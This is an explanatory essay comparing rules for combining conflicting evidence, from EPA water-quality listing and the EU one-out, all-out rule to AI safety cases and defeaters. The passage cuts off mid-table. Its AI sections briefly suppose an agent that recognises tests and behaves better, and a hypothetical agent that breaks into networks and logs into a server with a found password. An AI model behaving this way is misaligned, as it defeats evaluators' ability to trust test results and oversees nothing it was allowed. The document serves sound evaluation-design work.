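US states had three ways to examine the water in their rivers and lakes, and the results sometimes conflicted. In 1991, the EPA told states to count a stretch of water as failing if it failed any one of the three.

### What happens when a state lists a river

Under the Clean Water Act, each state decides what its waters are for, such as swimming, drinking or supporting fish, and sets criteria to protect each use. A criterion can be a number, like a maximum concentration of copper, or a description of the condition the water should be in. The uses, the criteria and a policy to stop clean waters from getting worse make up the state's water quality standards.

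The state has to list and rank the waters that fall short of these standards even after polluters have installed the technology that the Act requires. It then works out a "total maximum daily load" for each, the largest amount of a pollutant that the water can receive and still meet the standard. A listing commits the state to a plan that may tighten limits on factories and sewage works upstream, but it doesn't close the river.

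The EPA's guidance on these decisions, *Water Quality Standards Attainment Decisions* (2002), requires states to consider all existing and readily available data, even if another state collected it.

### Three ways to examine a river

| Method | What it involves | What it can detect that the others may miss | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Measuring individual substances and comparing them with limits | A known pollutant at a harmful level, before the wildlife shows any effect | Misses substances nobody measured and the combined effects of several pollutants |
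| Toxicity test | Exposing live organisms to a sample of water, sediment or waste water | Harm from unknown mixtures of chemicals | Uses only a few species, under laboratory conditions |
| Biological survey | Counting the fish, insects or algae that live there and comparing them with those in similar, little-disturbed waters | Damage from spills, excess nutrients or a ruined habitat | Cannot identify the cause, and may miss pollutants that build up slowly |

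Chemistry and toxicity tests show only whether the water could support healthy wildlife, while a survey measures the wildlife directly. It might therefore seem natural to let a good survey result overrule a bad chemical one.

EPA's *Policy on the Use of Biological Assessments and Criteria* rejects this. Some pollutants accumulate in sediment or fish, where they can threaten wildlife and people for many years while barely changing which species live in the river. The 2002 guidance adds that a survey may miss a new source of stress that has not yet affected the wildlife.

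### The policy of independent application

The group that drafted the policy considered having states judge the relevance of each method case by case, but chose "independent application" instead. Under this approach, a state should act if any one method shows that a water body does not meet its standard, even if another method finds nothing wrong.

"Independent" has neither of its earlier meanings here. It means that each result can decide the matter alone.

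One of the EPA's two main reasons was that each method detects different kinds of damage. If engineers straighten a stream and destroy the gravel beds where insects live, a survey will find few insects even though chemical tests show that the water is clean. Both results are correct, but the chemical tests don't detect the damage to the stream.

The other reason was legal. The Clean Water Act aims to restore and maintain the "chemical, physical, and biological integrity" of the nation's waters, so a river that is sound in only two of these respects falls short of the goal.

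The legal argument shows that a state has to protect all three kinds of integrity, but a failing result can still be wrong. For example, a laboratory may contaminate a sample, or a biologist may survey a stream just after a flood. The policy therefore lets a state repeat a doubtful assessment with more intensive or more accurate methods.

The EPA did not expect the rule to matter often. In *Final Policy on Biological Assessments and Criteria*, the memo that sent the policy to the agency's regional offices, Brandes (1991) wrote that apparent conflicts should be rare. This fits poorly with the claim that the methods detect different kinds of damage, unless those kinds usually occur together.

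In the Ohio comparison mentioned earlier, however, chemical and biological results disagreed in nearly half of the cases, and in those cases the verdict depended on the rule for combining them. A one-failure rule counts all of those waters as damaged, while a rule that requires both methods to fail counts none of them. A regulator therefore can't treat conflicts as rare. Their frequency doesn't show that independent application is wrong, though, because methods that detect different kinds of damage should disagree fairly often.

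### Objections to the policy

Two states objected to the draft. One complained that biological surveys would increase the work of controlling pollution. The EPA agreed that they probably would, but replied that the Act required it to protect biological integrity. The other objected to independent application. The EPA answered that it had considered other ways to combine the data and thought this one was the most appropriate "at this time". It added that anyone who doubted a result could collect better data.

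In *Independent Applicability of Chemical and Biological Criteria/Standards and Effluent Toxicity Testing*, Lee and Jones-Lee (1995) make a more detailed case against the policy. They describe a 1992 workshop where audience members asked EPA officials about a river with healthy fish, no sign of toxicity in tests and a chemical concentration above the limit. The officials replied that the polluter would still have to lower the concentration or get the standard changed.

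Lee and Jones-Lee, two consultants in California, thought this wasteful. They argued that the EPA had designed its chemical criteria as cautious, worst-case estimates to warn of possible problems, but that regulators had come to treat a breach as a harm in itself.

Lee and Jones-Lee's main example is copper in San Francisco Bay. After a study of local conditions, regulators raised the limit from 2.9 to 4.9 micrograms per litre. The bay's water often contained 10 to 15 micrograms per litre, yet it was not toxic to the species on which the EPA had mainly relied to set its criterion. According to Lee and Jones-Lee, much of the copper was in forms that organisms could not absorb. The usual method for adjusting the limit involves adding absorbable copper to samples, so they thought it could not account properly for the inert copper already in the bay.

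Changing a standard was also expensive. Lee and Jones-Lee put the cost of attempts to develop local standards at more than $300,000 for the San Francisco Bay area and more than $1.1 million for the Santa Ana River.

They proposed using the chemical criteria only to trigger an investigation. Toxicity tests of the river water or surveys of its wildlife would then decide the matter, with separate checks for pollutants that build up in fish. A polluter who chose not to pay for these studies would have to meet the worst-case limits. This default is useful because it gives polluters a reason to produce evidence and keeps those limits in force if they don't.

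The copper example is good evidence that a chemical limit can be too strict for a particular place. It doesn't show how often this happens, and Lee and Jones-Lee don't give error rates for any of the three methods. Their proposal also works only if the toxicity tests and surveys are sensitive enough to justify clearing a river. A survey that misses a slow effect would wrongly clear the river, which is the risk the EPA wanted to avoid.

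The two sides also disagreed about what to protect. Lee and Jones-Lee wanted to prioritize fish and shellfish that the public values, and doubted that people would pay to protect water fleas where doing so would not improve fishing. The EPA read the law as covering the whole community of organisms. No rule for combining results can settle this disagreement, because a river with thriving bass and no water fleas would meet one goal and fail the other.

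### Grounds for discounting a result

By 2002, the EPA had made the policy more flexible. It explained that the policy, originally written for pollution permits, worked slightly differently in listing decisions. If any one type of data shows a breach of the standard, the state should "most likely" list the water. But a state doesn't have to let a single bad sample outweigh all other data, and it should consider data quality and site conditions.

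When results conflict, *Water Quality Standards Attainment Decisions* recommends this order of work:

1. Check whether differences in data quality explain the conflict. The state can look at the sampling and laboratory methods, correct the data, or give more weight to the better dataset.
2. If data quality does not explain it, check whether local conditions do. For example, a metal may be less toxic in this river's water, or the local species may have adapted to it. The state may then have to change the standard for that water.
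3. If neither explanation works, send the case to the EPA, which wanted such examples so that it could refine the policy.

The EPA illustrates this with three simplified cases. It rates the quality of each dataset from 1 (lowest) to 4 (highest).

| Water | Failing result | Passing results | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short stretch of rural stream | Too little dissolved oxygen upstream (quality 1) | Bottom-dwelling animals (2), habitat (2) | Meets the standard, or inconclusive |
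| Coastal blackwater stream | Acidity outside the permitted range (3) | Bottom-dwelling animals (2) | Impaired, but check whether local conditions explain the conflict |
| Urban stream | Bottom-dwelling animals (4) | Fish (4), sediment toxicity (4), chemistry (2) | Impaired |

The EPA considers the urban stream impaired because the one failing result is reliable and nothing suggests that it is mistaken. The stream passes on the other three counts, two of them based on data of the highest quality, so a majority rule would clear it. For the rural stream, the failing result comes from weak data, so the state can rely on the survey and the habitat assessment or wait for more monitoring.

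Decaying plants make blackwater streams naturally acidic, so an ordinary limit on acidity may be wrong for them. Under the EPA's approach, the state still treats the blackwater stream as impaired while it investigates. If the acidity turns out to be natural, the state writes a new limit for that stream and keeps the measurement on record.

The guidance also recommends re-examining all the datasets when there is reason to doubt a failing result. People are more likely to look for mistakes in results they dislike, and a state that rechecked only its failures would remove false alarms without catching any results that had wrongly passed the water.

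Some states set their own requirements for data quality. Montana scored its data on habitat, biology and chemistry from 1 to 4 each, and generally needed a total of at least 6 to reach a verdict. It made an exception for overwhelming evidence of damage, such as a single credible measurement that exceeded the limit for long-term exposure by 250%. The state listed no similar exception for overwhelming evidence of health, so data scoring below 6 could sometimes establish that a water was damaged but not that it was healthy.

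Idaho judged each type of data separately, then combined them into an overall score and treated that score as another independent measure. A combined score can detect moderate damage that shows up in several results but isn't severe enough to fail any of them. But if a good score could also cancel a clear failure, Idaho would have replaced its one-failure rule with a weighing rule.

### One-out, all-out in Europe

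The EU's Water Framework Directive sorts the ecological condition of lakes and rivers into five classes: high, good, moderate, poor and bad. It required all waters to reach at least "good" by 2015, and governments had to restore those that fell short.

Biologists assess a lake by looking at several groups of organisms, such as fish, plants and floating algae. Under the one-out, all-out rule, the lake's class is that of the worst group. The directive requires only that the overall class be the lower of two results, one biological and one physical and chemical. *Integrated assessment of ecological status and misclassification of lakes* (Moe, Lyche Solheim and colleagues, 2015) points out that the directive doesn't specify how to combine the results for different groups of organisms into one biological result. Official guidance in 2005 recommended one-out, all-out for this as a precaution, on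 the grounds that if one part of the ecosystem is damaged, something is wrong with the whole.

The European rule can therefore produce a failing result within what US regulators would call a single method. If a survey covers five groups of organisms, a lake can fail on any one of them before regulators consider its chemistry.

### Ten Polish lakes

Moe and colleagues compared four rules on ten lakes in the catchment of the river Wel in Poland. Data from 2009 covered five groups: floating algae, algae on underwater surfaces, larger plants, small invertebrates and fish. Each group had a score based on comparison with an undisturbed lake. On a common scale from 0 to 1, "good" begins at 0.6 and "high" at 0.8.

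The table shows how many lakes fell into each class. Moe and colleagues had less confidence in the invertebrate scores, so they excluded these scores from one rule and gave them a weight of 10% in another, compared with 22.5% for each of the other groups.

| Rule | Good | Moderate | Poor | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-out, all-out | 0 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| One-out, all-out without invertebrates | 0 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
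| Average | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Weighted average | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

Under one-out, all-out, all ten lakes need restoration. Under the weighted average, three do not.

One lake, Dąbrowa Mała, changed class twice as the method of combining its results changed. Its fish scored 0.96 and its surface algae 0.82, both high. Its plants scored 0.59 (moderate), its floating algae 0.39 and its invertebrates 0.38 (both poor). Under one-out, all-out, the lake is poor. The average uses class numbers from 1 for high to 5 for bad, which gives (1 + 1 + 3 + 4 + 4) / 5 = 2.6. This rounds to 3, or moderate. Giving the invertebrate result less weight lowers the average to about 2.4, which rounds to 2, or good.

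With the same data, changing the weight of one group was enough to exempt the lake from compulsory restoration. Moe and colleagues warn that someone could choose weights to get the result they want.

### How measurement error makes the rule stricter

Moe and colleagues then tested how stable the verdicts were. For each group in each lake, they treated the measured score as correct and drew 10,000 new scores around it to simulate repeating the survey with random error. They used an estimated level of error, then double and triple that level, and counted how often a lake changed class.

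The overall rate of changes did not differ significantly among the four rules, but their direction did. Both averages gave significantly fewer overly harsh verdicts than one-out, all-out did, and the plain average gave significantly more overly lenient ones. As measurement error grew, the total number of changes rose under both one-out, all-out rules but not under the averages.

The evidence that harsh verdicts in particular became more common with greater error was slightly weaker (*p* = 0.062, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05). The researchers also had to assume the size of the error for fish and invertebrates because they had too few samples to estimate it.

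A more basic limitation is that nobody knew the true condition of the lakes. The study compared each rule's new verdicts with the same rule's original verdict, so it shows how consistent each rule is but can't show which rule was right about Dąbrowa Mała.

A calculation with two invented lakes shows both sides of the problem. In the healthy lake, all five groups have a true score of 0.65, just inside "good". In the damaged lake, four groups have a true score of 0.75, but the fifth has only 0.50. Measurement errors follow a bell curve and are independent between groups. The table shows how often each lake would fall below "good". The average here uses the scores instead of the class numbers.

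| Typical error (standard deviation) | Healthy lake, one-out, all-out | Healthy lake, average | Damaged lake, one-out, all-out | Damaged lake, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 58% | 1% | 98% | under 0.1% |
| 0.10 | 84% | 13% | 88% | 1% |
| 0.15 | 90% | 23% | 87% | 7% |

One-out, all-out depends on the lowest of five scores, and random error tends to push the lowest score down. An unlucky low score for one group counts against the lake even if another group gets a lucky high score. At the largest error, the rule fails the healthy lake slightly more often than the damaged one, so the regulator can learn almost nothing from the verdict about which lake is which. The healthy lake was chosen to be close to the limit, and one with scores of 0.9 would rarely fail.

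The average has the opposite weakness. It almost never detects the damaged lake, even when the measurements are very accurate, because good results from the four healthy groups offset the bad result from the fifth.

Measuring more groups has a similar effect to increasing the error. With an error of 0.05, the healthy lake would fail 16% of the time if biologists measured one group, 40% if they measured three and 58% if they measured five.

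Caroni and colleagues (2013), in *Combination of multiple biological quality elements into waterbody assessment of surface waters*, compared rules for combining results from several biological groups, using both simulated and real monitoring data. One-out, all-out was the strictest of these rules. It gave acceptable results when measurement error was not too high and the groups responded to different pressures. Adding groups was especially problematic when they all responded to the same pressure.

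Moe and colleagues report that Caroni and colleagues used two to four groups of organisms from Swedish lakes and varied the standard deviation of the error from almost zero to 0.25. As the error increased, wrong verdicts and the bias towards harsh verdicts both grew more under one-out, all-out than under averaging. The two studies therefore agree on different lakes, though they used the same simulation method and would share any flaw in it.

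The *WISER final report* (2012), from an EU research project on assessing waters, also advises caution with the rule. One fix is to leave out the least reliable group, which reduces false alarms, but that group may be the one in most danger. Moe and colleagues add that biologists may eventually stop monitoring a group whose results are never used. They suggest that regulators could report the uncertainty, for example by describing a lake as 60% likely to be poor and 40% likely to be moderate. That would show which verdicts are close, although the government would still have to decide whether to restore the lake.

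### Reading the pattern of results

Ecologists who study polluted sediment often use a different approach, the sediment quality triad. They measure the chemicals in the sediment, test its toxicity in the laboratory and survey the animals that live in it. They then look for an explanation that fits all three results.

| Chemistry | Toxicity test | Survey of animals | Usual interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
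| Fail | Fail | Fail | Strong evidence that pollution has caused damage |
| Pass | Pass | Pass | Strong evidence that it has not |
| Fail | Pass | Pass | The pollutants are in a form that animals can't absorb |
| Pass | Fail | Pass | A chemical that nobody measured may be able to cause damage |
| Pass | Pass | Fail | Something other than toxic chemicals has changed the wildlife |
| Fail | Fail | Pass | Toxic chemicals are causing stress but have not yet changed the wildlife |
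| Pass | Fail | Fail | A toxic chemical that nobody measured is causing damage |
| Fail | Pass | Fail | The animals can't absorb the pollutants, or something else has changed the wildlife |

The copper in San Francisco Bay fits the third row if the bay's wildlife was healthy. A rule that counted failures would treat that row the same as the fourth and fifth rows, which have different causes and call for different action. In the fourth, scientists need to look for a chemical that the tests missed. In the fifth, removing chemicals from the sediment would not help, because the cause may be dredging or a lack of oxygen.

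The table does not show which patterns justify a clean-up. A regulator could read the sixth row as a reason to act before the wildlife declines or as a reason to keep watching. The interpretations also hold only if all three results are correct, so a survey too small to detect a decline could put a site in the wrong row. The triad is therefore more useful for deciding what to investigate than as a replacement for a combination rule.

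### Two lists

The US National Research Council, which advised the federal government on science, proposed another solution in 2001. States would keep a preliminary list of waters that might be impaired and an action list of those that needed a clean-up plan. A suspicious result based on weak data would put a river on the preliminary list. The state would then collect more data and either move the river to the action list or drop it from the preliminary list.

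With a single list, deciding that a result deserves attention also means deciding that it justifies expensive action. The proposal separates these decisions. How well this works depends on how easily a river gets onto the preliminary list, which the figures from the earlier comparison of the 10% exceedance rule with statistical tests can illustrate. As before, a false alarm means listing a river that exceeds the limit 10% of the time, and a miss means failing to list one that exceeds it 25% of the time.

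| Procedure | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Take 34 samples from every river | 12% | 11% |
| Take 10 samples; if at least 1 exceeds the limit, take 34 more | 8% | 16% |
| Take 10 samples; if at least 2 exceed the limit, take 34 more | 3% | 33% |

In each case, the state lists the river if at least 6 of the 34 samples exceed the limit. The two-list procedures save work because many clean rivers need only 10 samples. But a polluted river that passes the first stage is not tested again, so requiring two exceedances at that stage doubles the number of polluted rivers missed. A preliminary list should therefore be easy to get onto. It also needs a deadline, or a state could leave a river there indefinitely to avoid paying for a plan.

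### What carries over to AI

The three water methods roughly correspond to the three kinds of AI evidence. A chemical measurement is like a capability probe, since both can detect something dangerous without showing that it has caused harm. A toxicity test is like a behavioural test, since both measure a response in a staged situation. A wildlife survey is like deployment monitoring, since both record what has happened in the real setting.

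The EPA's approach to discounting results also carries over well to AI testing. With the invented agent, the company would first check the quality of the hacking probe. If the probe was flawed, the company could set aside the six break-ins and run a new probe. Otherwise the result would stand, however many clean office tasks the agent had completed. If the company thought its limit was too strict, it could change it, but only openly and for a stated reason.

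That last step is harder to enforce in AI. A US state has to change a published water standard, but an AI company may have written its own limit and be able to change it privately. Outsiders would need to see the old and new limits to judge whether the company had corrected a mistake or excused a failure.

The same arithmetic of measurement error applies to both fields, but AI companies have much less data for studying their tests' errors. Ohio could compare methods at more than 2,500 sites. A company may have only a handful of comparable models, and its next model may differ from all of them.

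A river also does not react to being tested, so Lee and Jones-Lee could reasonably treat a thriving fish population as strong evidence against a chemical warning. An AI model may recognise a test and behave differently. That mostly produces false passes, because a model would usually have much less reason to fake a failure. Letting passes outweigh a valid failure is therefore riskier for an AI system than for a river.

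Repeating a measurement, the usual remedy for a doubtful result, is also less useful when a model reacts to being tested. Although more samples can correct an unlucky result from a river, rerunning a test that the model can detect will not correct a false pass.

A capable AI agent that is now harmless is less likely to stay that way than copper bound to particles. Bound copper generally stays harmless unless the water's chemistry changes. The agent may be harmless because of its training or safeguards, and attackers will look for ways around both.

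The consequences of errors also differ between rivers and AI systems. A wrong listing can waste money on studies and restoration, while a missed one leaves a river polluted until the state reviews it again. Some of that damage may be permanent, but regulators often get another chance. Releasing an agent that can carry out serious cyberattacks could cause great harm before anyone can correct the mistake, and a company cannot recall a model once it has published the weights. For such harms, a miss is much worse relative to a false alarm than it is for most rivers, which favours the one-failure rule. For a chatbot that is occasionally rude, the two errors are closer in severity, and the European problem of excessive false alarms matters more.

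The two-list proposal may work better for AI than for water. A river on a preliminary list keeps receiving pollution while the state gathers more samples, but the company could put the agent's unexplained login on a preliminary list and block the agent's access to servers until the engineer explains what the instruction meant.

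## Safety cases, where evidence is weighed in an argument

The owner of a railway, aircraft or nuclear plant must usually show that it is safe enough before anyone may run it. The owner does this with a safety case, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines as a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. The default is the opposite for rivers, which stay off the list of impaired waters until something shows that they are polluted.

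### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system. Evidence is a test result, a record or anything else that establishes a fact. An argument is the reasoning that connects evidence to a claim, or a larger claim to the smaller ones that support it. Engineers usually draw the safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

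For the invented agent, the top claim might be that releasing it poses no unacceptable risk to other people's networks. Two smaller claims would support this:

- Misuse: users cannot get the agent to break into a network.
- Own initiative: the agent does not break into networks without being asked.

The top claim needs both. The company still has no evidence for the first, so the case fails regardless of the 6 break-ins.

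The break-ins limit how the company can repair its argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of safety argument for AI: the system cannot cause the harm (inability), safeguards would prevent the harm (control), or the system could cause the harm but would not (trustworthiness). The break-ins rule out the inability argument. A trustworthiness argument does not cover malicious users if the agent does what users ask, so the company needs evidence that its safeguards work.

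A safety case therefore reverses the burden of proof. The rules for combining results flag a system only if enough tests fail, whereas a safety case treats the claim that the system is safe as unproven until the company supports it. One unanswered failure blocks that claim, however many other tests the system passes. The company has then not shown the system to be safe, which is reason enough to withhold approval even though the failure does not prove that the system is dangerous.

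### Doubt about the evidence and doubt about the assumptions

Engineers often support one claim with two or more separate lines of evidence, which they call the legs of a multi-legged argument. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, cite a British defence standard in which one suggested leg was based on logical proof and another on statistical testing. The safety case for the Sizewell B nuclear power plant also used two legs to support a claim about its protection software.

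Bloomfield and Littlewood distinguish two reasons why a single leg may be too weak. In their example, engineers claim that a protection system fails fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the times it must act. They test it on 4,603 such "demands", and it never fails. If the test was valid, this result gives 99% confidence in the claim. The remaining 1% is doubt about the evidence, because a worse system could have passed by luck.

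The test is valid only if its demands are independent of one another and represent those in real use. The engineers may be wrong about this, which is doubt about the assumptions. Let *a* be the doubt that remains if the assumptions are true, and *p* the probability that they are false. If the engineers cautiously treat the claim as false whenever the assumptions are, their total doubt is

*a*(1 − *p*) + *p*.

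If *a* and *p* are both 1%, the total is about 2%. More testing reduces *a* but not *p*, so the total can never fall below *p*.

The same formula applies to the agent's office tasks. A clean record on 1,000 tasks gives about 95% confidence that the agent opens forbidden data in fewer than 0.3% of such tasks, which leaves 5% doubt. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent recognised the tasks as tests and behaved better because of it. The total doubt is then 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.1, or 14.5%. Another 100,000 tasks of the same kind would remove almost all of the 5% doubt, but the total would still be about 10%.

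A second leg of the argument can help if it rests on different assumptions. Bloomfield and Littlewood combine a testing leg with a mathematical proof that the software contains no faults. The proof is certain if the specification correctly states what the system must do. In their example, each leg's assumptions have a 10% chance of being false, and there is a further 10% doubt about the testing leg's evidence.

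| Argument | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| Testing alone | 81% |
| Proof alone | 90% |
| Both, if their assumptions are independent | 98.1% |
| Both, if their assumptions are always false together | 90% |

In the last row, testing adds nothing to the proof. Bloomfield and Littlewood think full independence is unlikely, because finding one false assumption suggests that the engineers do not understand the system well in general. They also cite a study showing that physicists were overconfident for more than a century about the accuracy of their estimates of constants such as the speed of light, even though many separate groups were checking them.

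One failed test affects the two legs very differently. The proof is meant to show that the software has no faults of a certain type, so a single failure caused by such a fault refutes it. The testing leg is meant to show only that failures are rare. One failure alongside 6,635 successes would still give 99% confidence that the system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. But the regulator might not accept this. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) says that the UK nuclear industry would treat any failure in such a test as unacceptable, whatever the statistics.

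### How errors spread between two legs

Littlewood and Wright modelled the same kind of argument as a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities in which arrows show how some affect others. Each quantity has a table of probabilities. The model covers the case where the system passes every test and also passes verification, the mathematical check against the specification. An expert has to supply these inputs:

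- how likely the specification is to be correct;
- how likely the "oracle" is to be correct, meaning the standard that testers use to tell right outputs from wrong ones;
- how strongly errors in the specification and the oracle go together;
- how likely the system is to be perfect, and how often it might fail if it is not, given a correct or an incorrect specification;
- how often verification wrongly fails a perfect system or passes a faulty one;
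- how many tests the engineers ran.

There are 12 numbers, and most are beliefs rather than measurements. Littlewood and Wright also cautiously assumed that a system always passes verification against an incorrect specification and that an incorrect oracle never detects a failure.

The argument's two legs share a weakness because a mistake in the specification can also cause a mistake in the oracle. One calculation assumed a 20% chance that the specification was wrong. If the oracle was always right when the specification was wrong, the doubt left after both legs succeeded was about 0.02%. If the oracle was always wrong in those cases, the same successful results left 9.8% doubt.

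With less extreme inputs, the second leg usually helped moderately. In a favourable case, each leg alone left a doubt of 12%, and together they left 4.5%. Multiplying the two doubts as if they were independent would have given 1.4%. In another case, testing alone left a doubt of 7.4%, and adding verification reduced it only to 6.2%.

### Good results that lower confidence

More strangely, the model can also lower confidence in a system that passes every test. In one example, an expert was 99.6% confident that a system failed on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. After the system passed all 17,921 tests, the expert's confidence fell to 66.8%.

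The expert's inputs imply that a system built to a correct specification would fail on about 4 in 10,000 demands, so the tests should have produced about seven failures. They recorded none, which could mean that the system was unusually good or that the oracle was missing failures. The probability of a faulty oracle rose from 0.6% to 47%. A faulty oracle made a faulty specification more likely, which in turn made an unreliable system more likely.

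A second leg can also weaken the argument when it succeeds. In another example, the expert began with 80% confidence. Successful verification alone would have raised this to 96.6%, and successful testing alone to 99.96%. With both, confidence was only 96.7%, lower than with testing alone. The expert had thought that even a system with a correct specification had only about a 1% chance of being perfect, so a successful verification was surprising, and a faulty specification was a plausible explanation for it.

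Littlewood and Wright found these cases by searching for unusual combinations of inputs. They concede that some of the beliefs may be unrealistic, and they take no position on whether real experts would hold them. The cautious assumptions also strengthen the effect, because under them a faulty specification guarantees a pass.

The general mechanism requires only a result that is better than expected and a test that might be broken. METR's concern about a future model with suspiciously few faults has the same form. If earlier versions of the invented agent had opened forbidden data in 1% of tasks, the company should have expected about ten cases in 1,000 tasks, so finding none would be a reason to check the test.

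### A calculation with two legs

Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, use a simpler method that needs only two numbers for each leg of the argument: how confident engineers are that the evidence is correct, and how strongly it would support the claim if it were.

In one example, the claim is that a complex algorithm is correct. The engineers are 90% confident that they ran and recorded their tests properly, but the tests cover only a small part of what the algorithm might do, so they give the claim 17% support. A formal proof would give the claim full support if it were right, but no expert has checked it yet, and the engineers are only 50% confident in it.

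The testing leg contributes 0.90 × 0.17 = 0.153, and the proof contributes 0.50 × 1 = 0.50. The claim lacks support only if both legs fail to provide it. If the legs are independent, the chance of this is (1 − 0.153) × (1 − 0.50) = 0.42, so the combined confidence is about 58%. This assumes the engineers have no other reason to believe the claim.

The calculation shows where more work would help. Complete confidence in how the engineers ran the tests would raise the total by less than one percentage point. If an expert's review raised confidence in the proof to 90%, the total would be about 92%.

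Now suppose both legs rely on the same specification, which has only an 80% chance of being correct. If the original figures ignored this doubt, the combined confidence falls to 0.80 × 58%, or 46%. Even a perfect test and a perfect proof could not raise confidence above 80%.

The original figures may already include the doubt about the specification. If so, the shared assumption matters less here, because the test contributes so little. The combined confidence is then about 56%, and it would still be 50% if the test's support overlapped completely with the proof's. The effect is larger for two strong legs. If each gives 90% confidence, together they give 99% when their doubts are independent and 90% when the doubts overlap completely, so complete overlap leaves ten times as much doubt.

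A tree diagram doesn't show this kind of sharing, because it places the legs on separate branches. Hobbs and his co-authors became interested in the problem after engineers discovered that a piece of test equipment had been out of calibration, which cast doubt on results throughout a finished safety case. They propose labelling every piece of evidence with the people and equipment that produced it. A program can then lower confidence in all the evidence that shares a label and recalculate confidence in the top claim.

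They tried this on an example safety case for a train control system, with 58 claims and 42 pieces of evidence. One reviewer had approved a 29-page report in under three hours, which the program marked as suspiciously fast. The same reviewer had approved almost all the verification reports. Doubting those approvals cut confidence in the top claim by about 68%. An AI company that already lists the grader, software and staff behind each test could run the same calculation.

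### Entering a failing result as a defeater

A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would undermine part of a safety case. Defeaters are central to Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. Barrett and colleagues describe three kinds. The examples below are doubts about the claim that the invented agent never uses access that nobody gave it. The company supports this claim with the 1,000 clean tasks.

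| Kind of defeater | What it attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim itself | The agent logged into a server with a password it had found |
| Undermining | The quality of the evidence | The software that recorded the tasks missed some of the agent's actions |
| Undercutting | The step from the evidence to the claim | The agent recognised the tasks as tests |

Once somebody enters the login as a defeater, the claim fails unless one of three responses works. The company can defeat the defeater, for example by showing that the engineer's instruction covered the login. It can change the system, perhaps by blocking the agent's access to servers, and rewrite the claim to match. It can also accept the login as a "residual doubt", but only if it can show that the remaining risk is small enough.

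More passes on the same office tasks would not answer the objection, because the login suggests that those tasks miss something. This is the main difference from a weighing rule, under which enough passes can offset a failure that no one has explained. Under Assurance 2.0, a single failure can raise an objection, as under a one-failure rule, but the company can resolve it with a good enough answer.

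Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, limit what a company may accept as a residual doubt. They sort such doubts into four classes:

- Significant: the doubt alone poses a risk above the acceptable threshold. The company has to treat it as a defeater and remove or reduce it.
- Minor: the doubt alone is below the threshold, but many like it could together exceed it.
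- Manageable: a group of minor doubts is still below the threshold in total.
- Negligible: even many doubts of this kind would not matter.

A finished case can contain only negligible doubts and minor ones that are manageable in total. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of software that scans code for faults and leaves warnings for people to check. Ten such warnings might be acceptable when a hundred would not be. When the company classifies a doubt, it has to consider how likely it is to have misjudged that doubt and the worst that could happen if it has. The unexplained login would be hard to call minor, because the agent can break into networks and the worst outcome is serious.

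### Putting a number on confidence

Even a sound safety case leaves some uncertainty, and Bloomfield and Rushby offer a way to estimate how much. They calculate confidence, meaning a person's estimate of the probability that a claim is true, only after checking the argument's logic and resolving its defeaters.

The calculation starts with the evidence, where Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish what engineers measured from the useful claim they draw from it. For the agent, the measured claim is that it opened no forbidden data in 1,000 tasks, and the useful claim is that it rarely does so in office work. An assessor estimates the probability of the useful claim given the measured one, multiplies it by the probability that any necessary conditions hold, and then works up the tree, combining the smaller claims at each step.

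The right way to combine confidences in smaller claims depends on how the claims are related. The table uses three such claims, with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

| How the claims are related | Calculation | Combined confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All must be true, and their doubts may be related in any way | Subtract the sum of the doubts from 1 | At least 55% |
| All must be true, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
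| Each covers an equal, separate part of the problem | Average the confidences | 85% |
| All address the same concerns, with complete overlap | Take the highest confidence | 90% |
| Each supports the whole claim, with independent doubts | Subtract the product of the doubts from 1 | 99.7% |

The same three numbers can therefore give a confidence anywhere from 55% to 99.7%. An assessor who mistakes three parts of a problem for three legs of one argument would report a doubt of 0.3% when it should be 15%. If nobody knows how far the legs overlap, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend trying different amounts of overlap. For example, two legs with 49% confidence each give 74% if they are independent, but anywhere from 49% to 98% depending on the overlap.

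One of their examples shows that the method still needs care. Two legs give 95% and 90% confidence separately, and 99.5% together. The assessor is only 90% confident that the legs are diverse and independent enough, and multiplying 99.5% by this figure gives about 89.5%, which is lower than either leg alone. This is too pessimistic if overlap is the only concern, because their rule for complete overlap would still give 95%.

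Confidence in the argument also affects the estimate of risk. Bloomfield and Rushby give the formula

*R* = *P* × *R*₁ + (1 − *P*) × *R*₂,

where *P* is the probability that the safety argument is correct, *R*₁ is the risk if it is, and *R*₂ is the risk without it. Suppose these risks are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, and the company is 95% confident in its argument. The overall risk is about 6 in 10,000. More than four-fifths of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so making the system slightly safer under that argument would help much less than checking the argument.

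### The dispute over numbers

In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA published a review of 12 methods for quantifying confidence in safety arguments. They changed some of the inputs in the inventors' own examples and found that every method could produce implausible answers. According to Barrett and colleagues, Graydon and Holloway also found that the inventors had usually illustrated their methods with examples instead of testing them in experiments or against historical records. They concluded that the methods needed more validation before anyone used them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service.

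Bloomfield and Rushby, who say their own method avoids these problems, describe several of the examples. In one, 19 of an argument's 20 supporting claims had high confidence and the other had very low confidence. Most methods still gave high confidence in the main claim, because the strong claims outweighed the weak one.

Another example concerned a system that was safe only if engineers had identified all its hazards. Graydon and Holloway varied the confidence that the list of hazards was complete.

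| Confidence that the list is complete | Confidence in safety, original method | Confidence in safety, Bloomfield and Rushby's method |
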